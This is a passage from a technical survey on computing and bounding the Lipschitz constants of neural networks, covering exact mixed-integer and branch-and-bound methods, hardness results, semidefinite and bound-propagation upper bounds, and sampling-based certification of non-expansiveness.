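If $x_i=0$, all the weights are equal and the output is the mean of the tokens. A small change in $x_i$ shifts weight towards the tokens at one end of the range, and the further apart the tokens are, the more this moves the average. The derivative at $x_i=0$ is

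$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N.$$

If $a$ is positive, the derivative has no upper limit because the variance can be arbitrarily large. For example, with $a=1$ and the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the variance is 66.7 and the derivative is 67, so moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output by about 0.67. With the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the derivative is about 6,667.

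This means the layer cannot be non-expansive over all real-valued inputs, however it is trained. A complete transformer could still have a finite Lipschitz constant if earlier layers keep the tokens small or later layers discard the affected outputs. Kim and colleagues also propose a version of attention that is based on distances between tokens and has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

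On a bounded convex domain, such as tokens with entries between 0 and 1, standard attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction matters little in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. But a finite constant can still be far above one, and Luo and colleagues note that the known bounds grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs. In the one-dimensional example, let the tokens range from $-R$ to $R$. With one token at zero and the others split equally between the two ends, the derivative is

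$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,aR^2+\frac1N,$$

which is at most one only if $aR^2\le1$. An attention layer can therefore be non-expansive on a bounded domain only if its learned weights are small enough for the range of its tokens.

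## Exact computation on small networks

A particular trained network may be non-expansive even though an expansive one can be built by hand. For a ReLU network, this depends on the norms of a finite number of matrices, one for each linear region. Algorithms published since 2020 find the largest of these norms exactly, which gives either a proof of non-expansiveness or a counterexample. So far they have handled networks with around a hundred ReLU units, and complexity theory makes it unlikely that any algorithm will be fast on every network.

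### Slopes at the kinks

An algorithm that searches a whole region has to assign some slope even where two linear regions meet. Jordan and Dimakis use Clarke's generalised Jacobian. To construct it at a point $x$, take every sequence of differentiable points that approaches $x$, collect the limits of their Jacobians, and add all weighted averages of these limits. For the function $|x|$ at zero, the limits are −1 and 1, so the generalised Jacobian is the whole interval between them. Writing $\partial F(x)$ for this set, their theorem states that on an open region $X$, which must also be convex,

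$$L(F,X)=\sup_{x\in X}\;\sup_{G\in\partial F(x)}\|G\|.$$

The kinks never raise this maximum, because each matrix at a kink is a weighted average of matrices from neighbouring linear regions. The norm of a weighted average is at most the largest norm among the matrices being averaged.

Automatic differentiation can return a value outside this set because it assigns a slope to each ReLU separately. In the earlier example of the identity function, PyTorch returns the wrong slope at zero because it treats both ReLUs as inactive there, a combination that no nearby input produces.

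The problem arises when two units switch at the same point. Jordan and Dimakis exclude this with a condition called general position, which requires that the sets of inputs at which $k$ different units switch meet only in a set of dimension $d-k$. In a plane, two switching lines may cross at a point, but a third may not pass through it. For networks in general position, every slope that the chain rule can produce belongs to the generalised Jacobian. For other networks, the computed maximum slope can be too high but not too low, because the correct slopes remain among the candidates. An exact search might then fail to prove that a non-expansive network is non-expansive, but this error would not lead to a false proof.

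### Encoding the network as a mixed-integer program

LipMIP, the algorithm of Jordan and Dimakis, turns the search into a mixed-integer program. Such a program maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable $a$ that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. If interval arithmetic shows that the unit's input $z$ always lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, two inequalities link $a$ to $z$:

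$$l\,(1-a)\le z\le u\,a.$$

The unit's output is $h=a\,z$. A product of two variables is not linear, but because $a$ can only be 0 or 1, four linear inequalities express it:

$$z-u(1-a)\le h\le z-l(1-a),\qquad l\,a\le h\le u\,a.$$

Earlier programs for checking robustness encode only this forward pass. LipMIP adds the backward pass, which computes the slopes. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of a score with respect to the outputs of layer $k$. The gradient one layer earlier is

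$$g_{k-1}=W_k^\top(a_k\odot g_k),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This again contains only products of a 0–1 variable and a bounded number, so the same kind of inequalities work. Both passes share the variables $a$, which ensures that the program considers only slopes that some input in the region actually produces. The objective is the sum of the absolute entries of $g_0$ if the maximum norm measures input changes, or the largest absolute entry if the 1-norm does. The Euclidean norm involves squares and does not fit this linear form.

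The inequalities for $a$ printed in the paper's appendix differ from those above and exclude some valid inputs. With $l=-2$ and $u=1$, they rule out $z=-0.5$ for either value of $a$. A program that used them could miss the steepest region, so a proof of this kind is valid only if the encoding is correct.

Consider the function

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-0.1)$$

on the interval from −1 to 1. Each layer has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the layer-product bound is 2. The slope is $a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ show whether the two units are active. The first requires $x\ge0.1$ and the second $x\le-0.1$, so both cannot be active at once and the function is non-expansive. If $a$ and $b$ could be fractions, the program would allow $a=b=10/11$ at $x=0$ and would give a bound of only 1.82. This linear relaxation is much faster to solve, but here the proof depends on the whole-number restriction.

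A solver keeps an upper and a lower bound on the maximum and narrows the gap between them. It can stop as soon as the upper bound is at most one or the lower bound is above one. If the true constant is close to one, stopping early saves little time. Jordan and Dimakis tested random networks whose exact constants averaged 1.009. The linear relaxation gave an average bound of 5.5. Stopping when the gap reached 10% lowered the bound to 1.10 but took 356 seconds on average, compared with 363 seconds for the exact answer.

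### Splitting the region for the Euclidean norm

*LipBaB* handles the Euclidean norm by dividing the input region. It first determines which units are certainly active in the region, certainly inactive or undecided. The slope of an undecided unit can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so it is represented by that interval. Multiplying the layers' weight matrices together with these intervals bounds the absolute value of every entry of the Jacobian, and the norm of the matrix of bounds is an upper bound on the gain.

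The algorithm then takes the part of the region with the highest bound, splits it where its first undecided unit switches, and computes new bounds for the pieces. It discards any piece whose bound is below a norm already found elsewhere. When a piece has no undecided units left, the network is linear there and the norm is exact. For the function above, the first bound is 2. Splitting at $x=0.1$ gives a right-hand piece with slope exactly 1 and a left-hand piece on which only the second unit is undecided. The left-hand piece therefore also has a bound of 1, and the proof needs no further splits.

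The pieces have flat sides, whereas a Euclidean perturbation ball is round. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a similar scheme that also accepts round balls. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) instead compute an upper bound on the constant by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, and then run a test that can confirm that the bound is exact. This is intractable for hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that agrees with the original near the chosen input.

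*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends the splitting method to any continuous piecewise linear network, including those with GroupSort, an activation that sorts values within small groups. On four ReLU networks, it reproduced the published LipBaB constants to more than ten decimal places.

### Errors of common estimates

Jordan and Dimakis used the exact values to measure the errors of other methods. They trained 20 networks with three hidden layers of 20 units to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, and computed the constant for each network in 20 randomly placed balls of radius 0.1. They also trained 20 networks on synthetic data with ten inputs and computed the constant over the whole unit cube. In both cases, the constant was the largest change in a single score relative to the input change in the maximum norm. The table lists average times and errors relative to the exact constant.

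| Method | Type of result | MNIST, time | MNIST, error | Synthetic, time | Synthetic, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | 20.6 s | −37% | 1.8 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 69.2 s | 0 | 38.8 s | 0 |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | Upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| FastLip | Upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
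| LipSDP | Upper bound | 20.6 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| SeqLip | Estimate | 0.02 s | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |
| Layer product | Upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

Errors this large can change whether a network appears non-expansive. If sampling underestimates the Lipschitz constant by 42%, a network with a constant of 1.5 appears to have one of 0.87. If the layer product is 213% too high, a network with a constant of 0.5 gets a bound of 1.56. CLEVER evaluated 512,000 gradients per estimate, compared with 1,000 for random sampling, but still underestimated the constant by 37% on MNIST. It overestimated the constant on the synthetic data, so its result is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

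The comparison puts the last three methods at a disadvantage. They bound the Euclidean gain over all inputs, so Jordan and Dimakis had to multiply their results by $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for MNIST, to convert them to the maximum norm. Splittgerber compared Euclidean constants over the whole input space directly. For a small network that predicts the age of abalone, the layer product was 14.3 and the exact constant was 11.2. For one that predicts wine quality, the layer product was 5.86 and the exact constant was 1.74.

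LipSDP came within 0.1% of the exact constant for the abalone network. For the wine network, its tightest version returned 1.30, which is below the exact value and therefore not a valid upper bound. LipSDP also returned too low a value for a network trained on bicycle rentals, giving 5,895 when the exact constant was 10,802. Splittgerber attributes these results to runs that did not converge properly. Even a method that is proved sound can therefore produce a false certificate if its numerical solver does not converge properly.

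Splittgerber also trained 20 ReLU networks to reproduce the absolute value function, which is non-expansive. The networks' exact Lipschitz constants averaged 1.15, with a standard deviation of 0.20, while the layer product averaged 3.12. Ordinary training on a non-expansive target therefore brought the networks close to non-expansiveness but did not reliably achieve it.

### The exact constant under adversarial training

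Attack-based measurements can miss steep spots in a robust network. Jordan and Dimakis avoided this problem for one very small classifier by computing its Lipschitz constant exactly. The classifier had two inputs and hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 units, and its training data were 256 points in the unit square, divided into two classes in a patchwork. They trained it in several ways and computed the constant over the whole square every 25 epochs. For adversarial training, they replaced every training point with one perturbed by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack, with a step size of 0.1.

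The Lipschitz constant rose during training under every method, but FGSM training kept it lowest. A penalty on the squared weights led to a higher constant than no penalty, although one might expect it to make a network smoother. On this network, adversarial training therefore kept the largest gain lower than the other methods did, rather than just making it harder for an attack to find.

The result is weak evidence about image classifiers. The 256 training points cover the unit square fairly densely, so training on perturbed points influences the network almost everywhere. Photographs occupy a tiny part of their input space, and the result does not show what happens in the rest of it. The perturbations were also large for the data. Even if the points were spread as evenly as possible, neighbours would be only about 0.07 apart, so a perturbation of 0.1 can move a point past a neighbour from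 the other class. A network cannot classify all such perturbed points with confidence, and part of the reduction may come from smaller margins. In the usual image benchmarks, the perturbations are much smaller than the distances between classes.

The experiment also could not have shown much about a threshold of one. If a non-expansive network correctly classifies two points from different classes that are 0.07 apart, its margins at those points add up to at most 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 51% for each. Jordan and Dimakis plotted the constants as curves for a single dataset and compared training methods instead of testing for non-expansiveness.

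### Why no algorithm is fast on every network

Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is at most a given number $\ell$. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for every such network. Dividing the outputs by $\ell$ turns the question into whether the rescaled network is non-expansive, so deciding non-expansiveness is also NP-hard.

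A simple network shows where the difficulty lies:

$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^n\mathrm{ReLU}(a_r^\top x).$$

The network's gradient at $x$ is the sum of the vectors $a_r$ that belong to active units. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any subset of these vectors can form. If $s$ is that longest sum, the input $x=s$ attains the constant. Every vector in the subset has a positive inner product with $s$, because otherwise removing it would make the sum longer. Every other vector has a negative inner product with $s$, because otherwise adding it would make the sum longer. The input $s$ therefore activates exactly the units whose vectors sum to $s$. With 50 units there are about $10^{15}$ subsets, and finding the one with the longest sum is a hard combinatorial problem.

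Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that computing the Euclidean constant of this network is hard even though the network is convex, a property that often makes optimisation easy. The problem remains hard when the number of inputs $d$ is small. Under standard assumptions, the exponent of the network size in the running time must grow with $d$. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend the hardness to every $p$-norm and show that going through all linear regions is close to the best possible strategy in the worst case. One exception is the 1-norm constant of networks that are convex by construction, which they can compute in polynomial time.

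Depth can make the Lipschitz constant hard to compute even for a network with a single input. The small network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, and applying it 20 times in a row produces about a million linear pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses such folding to prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the constant within a factor of 22/21 for deep one-input networks.

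For the maximum norm and the 1-norm, Jordan and Dimakis prove that even a very rough approximation is hard. They turn a graph into a network whose Lipschitz constant equals the size of the graph's largest independent set, the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two. The network has one input and one main ReLU unit per vertex. A unit is active only if its own input is close to 1 and the inputs of all neighbouring vertices are close to −1, so two neighbours can never be active together. The weights ensure that each active unit adds exactly one to the sum of absolute slopes, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 for a triangle and 3 for three unconnected vertices.

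Independent sets are notoriously hard to approximate, and this difficulty carries over to the network. The theorem assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that the standard logic problem 3SAT cannot be solved in less than exponential time. Under this assumption, if $d$ now denotes the size of the network's description, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio of order $d^{1-c}$ for any constant $c>0$. Any upper bound that can be computed in polynomial time must therefore be extremely loose on some networks.

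The same construction reveals an asymmetry between proving non-expansiveness and refuting it. A single input at which the Jacobian norm is above one is enough to show that a network is expansive. Jordan and Dimakis note that confirming an upper bound is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, some non-expansive networks have no polynomial-length proof of non-expansiveness. A proof always exists, since one can list all the linear regions, but it may be too long to write down.

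### The largest networks so far

These theorems concern the worst networks of each size, so a particular network may still have a short proof. If a ball lies in a single linear region, computing one matrix norm is enough to determine whether the network is non-expansive there, however large the network is. Restricting the inputs to a smaller region generally makes the computation faster because fewer units are undecided. For a GroupSort network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 units, Splittgerber computed a Lipschitz constant of 4.23 over the whole input space in 377 seconds. With every input between −0.1 and 0.1, the computation took 5.1 seconds and the constant was 3.32.

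Adversarial training may also help, since Roth and colleagues found that it enlarges the linear regions around test images. Exact methods could exploit this, but Splittgerber's networks were trained generically, without any constraint, and the largest one solved had only 44 ReLUs and 13 inputs. That calculation took almost 11 hours. For a ReLU network of the same shape as the GroupSort network, the calculation did not finish in 12 hours. That network's 48 units allow up to 280 trillion activation patterns.

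Jordan and Dimakis handled larger networks within small balls. Their largest network had 120 ReLUs, eight inputs and 100 classes, and computing its constants in a ball of radius 0.1 took 98 seconds on average. The only adversarially trained network in either study is the FGSM classifier with two inputs and 80 ReLUs. By comparison, a standard 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 applies the ReLU to more than half a million values per image. Splittgerber expects splitting methods to handle only the smallest convolutional networks unless they exploit the structure of convolutions.

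## Provable upper bounds for larger trained networks

An upper bound of at most one on a network's gain proves that the network is non-expansive, even if the bound is not exact. Methods that compute only an upper bound can handle networks with thousands of units instead of about a hundred, but their bounds for trained networks are usually well above one. Sometimes this is because the network is expansive. In other cases, the method ignores which units can be active together, and its bound would stay above one even if the true gain were one.

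### How the layer product overshoots

The function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

equals $x$ for every number $x$, so its gain is exactly one. As a network, it has a first layer that maps $x$ to $(x,-x)$, two ReLUs, and a second layer that subtracts the second value from the first. Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the layer-product bound is 2. Ten of these blocks in a row still return $x$, but their bound is $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

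Treating the block as a sum also gives a bound of 2. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of its terms' constants, and both terms here have a constant of 1. The same rule can give loose bounds for residual networks, whose blocks return $x+g(x)$. If $g(x)=-x/2$, the block halves its input, but the rule gives a bound of 1.5. Ten such blocks shrink every distance about a thousandfold, but multiplying their bounds gives about 58.

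The bound in the first example is too large for the same reason as in the similar two-ReLU function that illustrated LipMIP. The slope of the block is $a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the slopes of the two ReLUs, and for every nonzero $x$ one of them is 1 and the other is 0. A method that uses only the fact that each slope lies between 0 and 1 must include the case $a=b=1$, so its bound is at least 2. For ten blocks, it must include the case where all 20 slopes are 1, so its bound is at least $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Any smaller bound requires some further fact about the ReLUs.

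### Averaged operators

A ReLU is the average of two simple functions:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v)=\tfrac12 v+\tfrac12|v|.$$

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Neural Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, use this to improve on the layer product. In a network with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the first half of the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so the two matrices act as the single matrix $W_2W_1$. The second half is non-expansive, and for it the layer product applies. The Euclidean gain is therefore at most

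$$\tfrac12\|W_2W_1\|+\tfrac12\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

In the earlier network, the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. With a ReLU between the layers, the network's true Lipschitz constant is still 1 and the layer product is still 4. Because $W_2W_1$ is the identity, the averaged bound is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot4=2.5$.

For deeper networks, the formula averages over every way of cutting the network into groups of consecutive layers. For each way, it multiplies the matrices within each group, takes the norm of each group's product, and multiplies these norms together. The average always lies between the norm of the product of all weight matrices and the layer product. For the block that returns $x$, both are 2, so the averaged bound is also 2.

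The method applies to any activation that is a weighted average of the identity, with weight $1-\alpha$, and a non-expansive function, with weight $\alpha$. Combettes and Pesquet show that $\alpha$ is one half for the ReLU, tanh and the exponential linear unit (ELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU), and about 0.546 for a slightly scaled-down Swish. For the absolute value and for sorting operations such as max-pooling, $\alpha$ is 1, and the formula reduces to the layer product. They also derive tighter constants, some in other norms, for activations that act on each unit separately. For instance, if all weights are non-negative, switching a unit off can only lower the entries of the Jacobian, so the network's gain is at most that of the linear network with the same weights.

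A network with $m$ layers has $2^{m-1}$ possible groupings, or about half a million for 20 layers. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports that, in tests on networks with ten units per layer, the averaged-operator method took 15 seconds for 15 layers and 734 seconds for 20.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, bounds the Euclidean gain by considering all layers at once. It also uses only the fact that each activation's slope lies in a known range. Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$, and let $\Delta v_j$ and $\Delta z_j$ be the resulting changes before and after ReLU number $j$. Because the ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, $\Delta z_j$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v_j$, which means that

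$$\Delta z_j(\Delta z_j-\Delta v_j)\le0.$$

LipSDP looks for non-negative multipliers $\lambda_j$ and the largest number $F$ for which

$$\|\Delta x\|^2-F\|\Delta y\|^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\,\Delta z_j(\Delta z_j-\Delta v_j)\ge0$$

holds whatever the changes are, where $\Delta y$ is the change in the output. In the real network the sum is never positive, so $\|\Delta x\|^2-F\|\Delta y\|^2$ cannot be negative and the gain is at most $1/\sqrt F$. The inequality is a condition on a single large matrix, and a semidefinite program can find the best multipliers. A cheaper version uses one multiplier for each layer instead of one for each unit.

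On the two small examples, the bounds compare as follows.

| Bound | Block that returns $x$ | Network that doubles and halves |
|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 1 |
| Layer product | 2 | 4 |
| Averaged operators, general formula | 2 | 2.5 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 2 | 2.125 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 2 | 1 |

For the first network, the best LipSDP multipliers are both 1, which gives $F=1/4$ and a bound of 2. For the second, multipliers of 0.5 and 8 give the exact constant, because each unit acts on its own coordinate and there are no combinations to rule out.

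The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, so LipSDP becomes slow for large networks. In the *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* tests, with 60 units per layer, LipSDP took 28 seconds for ten layers and 417 seconds for 25. For deeper networks, users can split the network into shorter pieces and multiply the pieces' bounds, but this brings back some of the looseness of multiplying bounds layer by layer.

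### Deciding which units can switch

The block that returns $x$ is easy to bound once the input is restricted to a small interval away from zero. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the first ReLU is always active and the second never is. Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, delete units that stay constant before computing the bound. If interval arithmetic shows that a ReLU's input is never positive in the ball, they remove its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the one after it, then multiply the spectral norms of the smaller matrices. Removing rows or columns never raises a spectral norm, so the new bound is at most the layer product. Here both matrices shrink to the single number 1. Each block passes on the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 unchanged, so the bound for ten blocks is also 1, which proves that the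 network is non-expansive on this interval.

This method needs little computation because it only repeats matrix-vector multiplications. On an interval that contains zero, however, both ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, so neither can be removed and the bound for ten blocks is 1,024 again. Units that are always active do not lower the bound either, because the method still multiplies the norms of separate layers.

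### Bound propagation on the Jacobian

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the Jacobian directly instead of multiplying norms. It uses the maximum norm for both inputs and outputs, so the gain is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the Jacobian.

Like LipBaB, the method first determines which units are undecided in the ball. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first. At an undecided unit, it has to bound the product of a slope between 0 and 1 and a Jacobian entry $J$ that is itself known only to lie between two limits, say −1.5 and 1.5. RecurJac, an earlier method, bounds the product by the same two limits whatever $J$ is. Shi and colleagues use sloping lines instead:

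$$\tfrac12J-0.75\;\le\;\text{slope}\cdot J\;\le\;\tfrac12J+0.75.$$

The gap between the limits is now 1.5 instead of 3. The lines also keep the dependence on $J$, so terms from different units can partly cancel further back in the network. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter.

If time remains, branch and bound improves the result. It takes the case with the loosest bound, picks an undecided ReLU, and splits that case in two, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. The table shows average bounds computed without this splitting for the first 100 test images of each dataset.

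| Data | Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Sloping lines | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST | 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer convolutional | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 6-layer convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet | 4-layer convolutional | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
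| TinyImageNet | 6-layer convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the new bound is almost 350 times smaller than the layer product but is still about a million times too large to prove non-expansiveness. Splitting lowered the bound for the fully connected MNIST network from 688 to 397 in under a minute. For the convolutional MNIST network, a minute of splitting lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459, because fixing a few of its many undecided units changes little.

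The exact mixed-integer method, LipMIP, can give a much looser upper bound than other methods when it runs out of time. On a small network with 128 units per hidden layer, its bound after 1,000 seconds was 457, compared with 49 for the layer product and 29 for bound propagation with splitting.

Splitting can also leave the bound too loose for the block that returns $x$. As Shi and colleagues describe it, a split fixes the slope of one unit and leaves the other units unchanged. Splitting on both ReLUs therefore produces a case in which both are active and the slope is 2. No nonzero input belongs to that case, but the bound stays at 2 unless the method checks for this. LipBaB, the exact method that divides the input region, avoids the problem because it recomputes which units can be active in each piece.

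### Layer-by-layer semidefinite bounds

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* combines the multipliers of LipSDP with information about the ball. For a Euclidean ball of radius $\delta$, it goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. It computes a certified bound $L_j$ on the gain from the network's input to the input of each unit $j$.
2. It runs the network on the centre of the ball. If unit $j$ receives the value $v_j$ there, it receives a value between $v_j-\delta L_j$ and $v_j+\delta L_j$ everywhere in the ball.
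3. It finds the smallest and largest slope that the activation can have on that range.
4. It chooses the layer's multipliers with a small semidefinite program that involves only two consecutive weight matrices, and passes a matrix that summarises the result to the next layer.

If the slopes of a whole layer are fixed, the layer is linear in the ball, and the algorithm merges its weight matrix with the next one. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to depth. The most accurate version gives each unit its own multiplier, a faster one uses a single multiplier per layer, and the fastest replaces the semidefinite programs with a formula. Because numerical solvers sometimes fail, the algorithm checks after each step that the matrix condition holds and switches to a simpler version if it does not.

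The following results are for a randomly generated ReLU network with five inputs and 15 layers of 40 units. The last three methods bound the gain only within a ball of radius 1, and the others bound it everywhere.

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 1,209 | – |
| Averaged operators | 56.8 | 93 s |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 10.1 | 14 s |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 3.9 | 21 s |
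| Layer by layer, formula | 31.8 | 0.2 s |
| Layer by layer, one multiplier per layer | 10.8 | 13 s |
| Layer by layer, one multiplier per unit | 6.2 | 25 s |

LipSDP gave a smaller upper bound for the whole input space than the layer-by-layer method gave for the ball alone. Choosing multipliers one layer at a time can loosen the bound more than local information tightens it. But the layer-by-layer method can handle larger networks. For a network with 70 layers of 120 units, it gave a bound of 4,764 in 24 minutes. LipSDP, applied to ten-layer pieces, gave 32,328, and the layer product gave $8\times10^{14}$.

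The bound can fall sharply as the ball shrinks. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 units, the most accurate version gave a bound of 84,710 at radius 1/5 and 0.0090 at radius 1/25. A smaller ball narrows the range of values that each unit can receive, which fixes more slopes. This lowers the bounds for the next layer and so narrows its ranges too. The largest gain in the ball of radius 1/25 is at least 0.0015, the Jacobian norm at the centre, and at most 0.0090. Because the upper bound is below 1, this network is provably non-expansive on that ball. For a five-layer network, the bound at the same radius was 0.946, which also proves non-expansiveness. These networks have random weights and only five inputs, and the 30-layer network's output barely changes near the chosen centre.

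*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* gives the smallest slope of the ELU as $\gamma$, a fixed parameter. But the slope at a negative input $v$ is $\gamma e^v$, which approaches zero for large negative inputs, so a proof that relied on the printed formula would be invalid. With the usual choice $\gamma=1$, the printed formula would also make every ELU linear, and the method would return the same number for every ball. The published bounds for ELU networks vary with the ball, so the software probably uses a different formula.

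### An ordinary and a regularised network

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* compares an ordinary network with a Jacobian-penalised one. Each has three hidden layers of 128 ELU units and at least 98% accuracy on MNIST. The penalty is on the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries, estimated with one random direction at a time. The bounds below were computed with one multiplier per layer and averaged over 20 points drawn at random from the valid input region. The failure rates come from a 40-step attack on the test set.

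| Ball radius | Ordinary, bound | Penalised, bound | Ordinary, failures | Penalised, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 2.48% | 1.97% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.04% | 1.90% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

At radius 1/2, all 20 points have practically the same bound, so the ball's location has almost no effect on the result. At radius 1/256, the bounds range from 14.6 to 21.1 for the ordinary network and from 5.5 to 9.7 for the penalised one, so the method does not certify either network as non-expansive on any of the balls. The penalised network could still be non-expansive on some of them, because its average bound more than halved between radius 1/128 and 1/256 and had not levelled off. Computing the Jacobian norm at each centre would be a quick check, since a value above one would rule out non-expansiveness on that ball.

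The bounds improve the margin certificate. For each point, the method computes a certified radius from the local bound in each ball, caps it at that ball's radius and keeps the largest result. The mean certified radius for the penalised network was 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the 0.0020 that follows from its layer-product bound of 236.4. The bound at radius 1/2 is already 3.94 times smaller than the layer product, so most of this improvement does not come from locality. The smaller balls contribute the remaining factor of about 1.56.

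The penalised network was not trained adversarially. Roth and colleagues proved that adversarial training is equivalent to a Jacobian penalty, but only under strict conditions, so these bounds cannot be used as bounds on an adversarially trained network.

For such a network, a certified bound is most informative next to an attack-based estimate for the same ball and norms, because the true maximum lies between the two. Measurements by Yang and colleagues show that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is expansive in the maximum norm in at least one ball, so no valid method can certify that it is non-expansive in all the balls in that norm. Their measurements do not rule out such a certificate in the Euclidean norm.

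Adversarial training could make certification easier or harder. With larger linear regions around test images, fewer units should switch inside a ball. But Liang and Huang found large layer norms in robust networks, and these widen the range that a method must allow for each unit. The method may then count units that never switch as undecided, so a network with a low measured gain may still have a high certified bound.

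### From certified balls to a population of inputs

Even if a method certified every ball it was given, the proof would cover only those balls. Random sampling can extend the result to a statement about the population from which the inputs came. Suppose we fix the network, the norm, the radius and the certification method, then draw 1,000 inputs independently and certify the ball around each one as non-expansive. Let $p$ be the share of inputs in the population whose balls the method would fail to certify. The probability that all 1,000 succeed is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This is less than 5% if

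$$p>1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx0.003.$$

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.3%. A valid method never certifies an expansive ball, so every expansive ball counts as a failure, and the same limit applies to the share of expansive balls. If one of the 1,000 balls had failed, the limit would be about 0.47%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 successes with no failures.

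An attack cannot replace the certificates in this argument. If an attack searched 1,000 sampled balls and found no gain above one, we could conclude only that it rarely finds such gains, which might still exist. A certificate proves a bound for the whole ball, so the only statistical step is generalizing from the sampled balls to the rest. Computing 1,000 bounds would take about three hours at 11 seconds per image, the time for the smaller CIFAR-10 network above, so the difficulty is getting the bounds down to one.

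The inputs must also be ones the network was not trained on. Adversarial training lowers the loss around the training images, so those images could pass much more often than others. Choosing the radius after seeing which balls pass would also bias the result, unless that radius were then tested on a fresh sample.

The guarantee applies only to the population that was sampled. Suppose that 0.2% of its images show night scenes and that the network is expansive around all of them. A sample of 1,000 would contain no night scene about 13% of the time, and all the balls could then pass. If someone used the network on a population where half the images show night scenes, it would be expansive on at least half the balls. We can still limit the failure rate if we know how much the population has changed. If no kind of input becomes more than ten times as common, the rate can rise at most tenfold,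 to 3%. There is no limit for kinds of input that never occurred in the original population, or for inputs chosen by an attacker.

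## Networks made non-expansive by design, retraining or smoothing

Proving that a network is non-expansive is much easier if we can change it. We can build it from layers that never increase distances, train it with a penalty on its certified bound, or average its output over random noise. The resulting proof applies only to the changed network, not to the original adversarially trained one. The changes also tend to reduce accuracy, and the certified accuracy of such networks is still lower than the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack.

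Dividing the logits by a certified Lipschitz bound would also make a network non-expansive, but it would leave the certified radii just as small. Useful certificates need margins that are large relative to the bound, and training has to produce them. Brau and colleagues give an example using one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2 on that image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a built-in Lipschitz bound certified a radius of 0.24 around the same image.

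### Layers with spectral norm at most one

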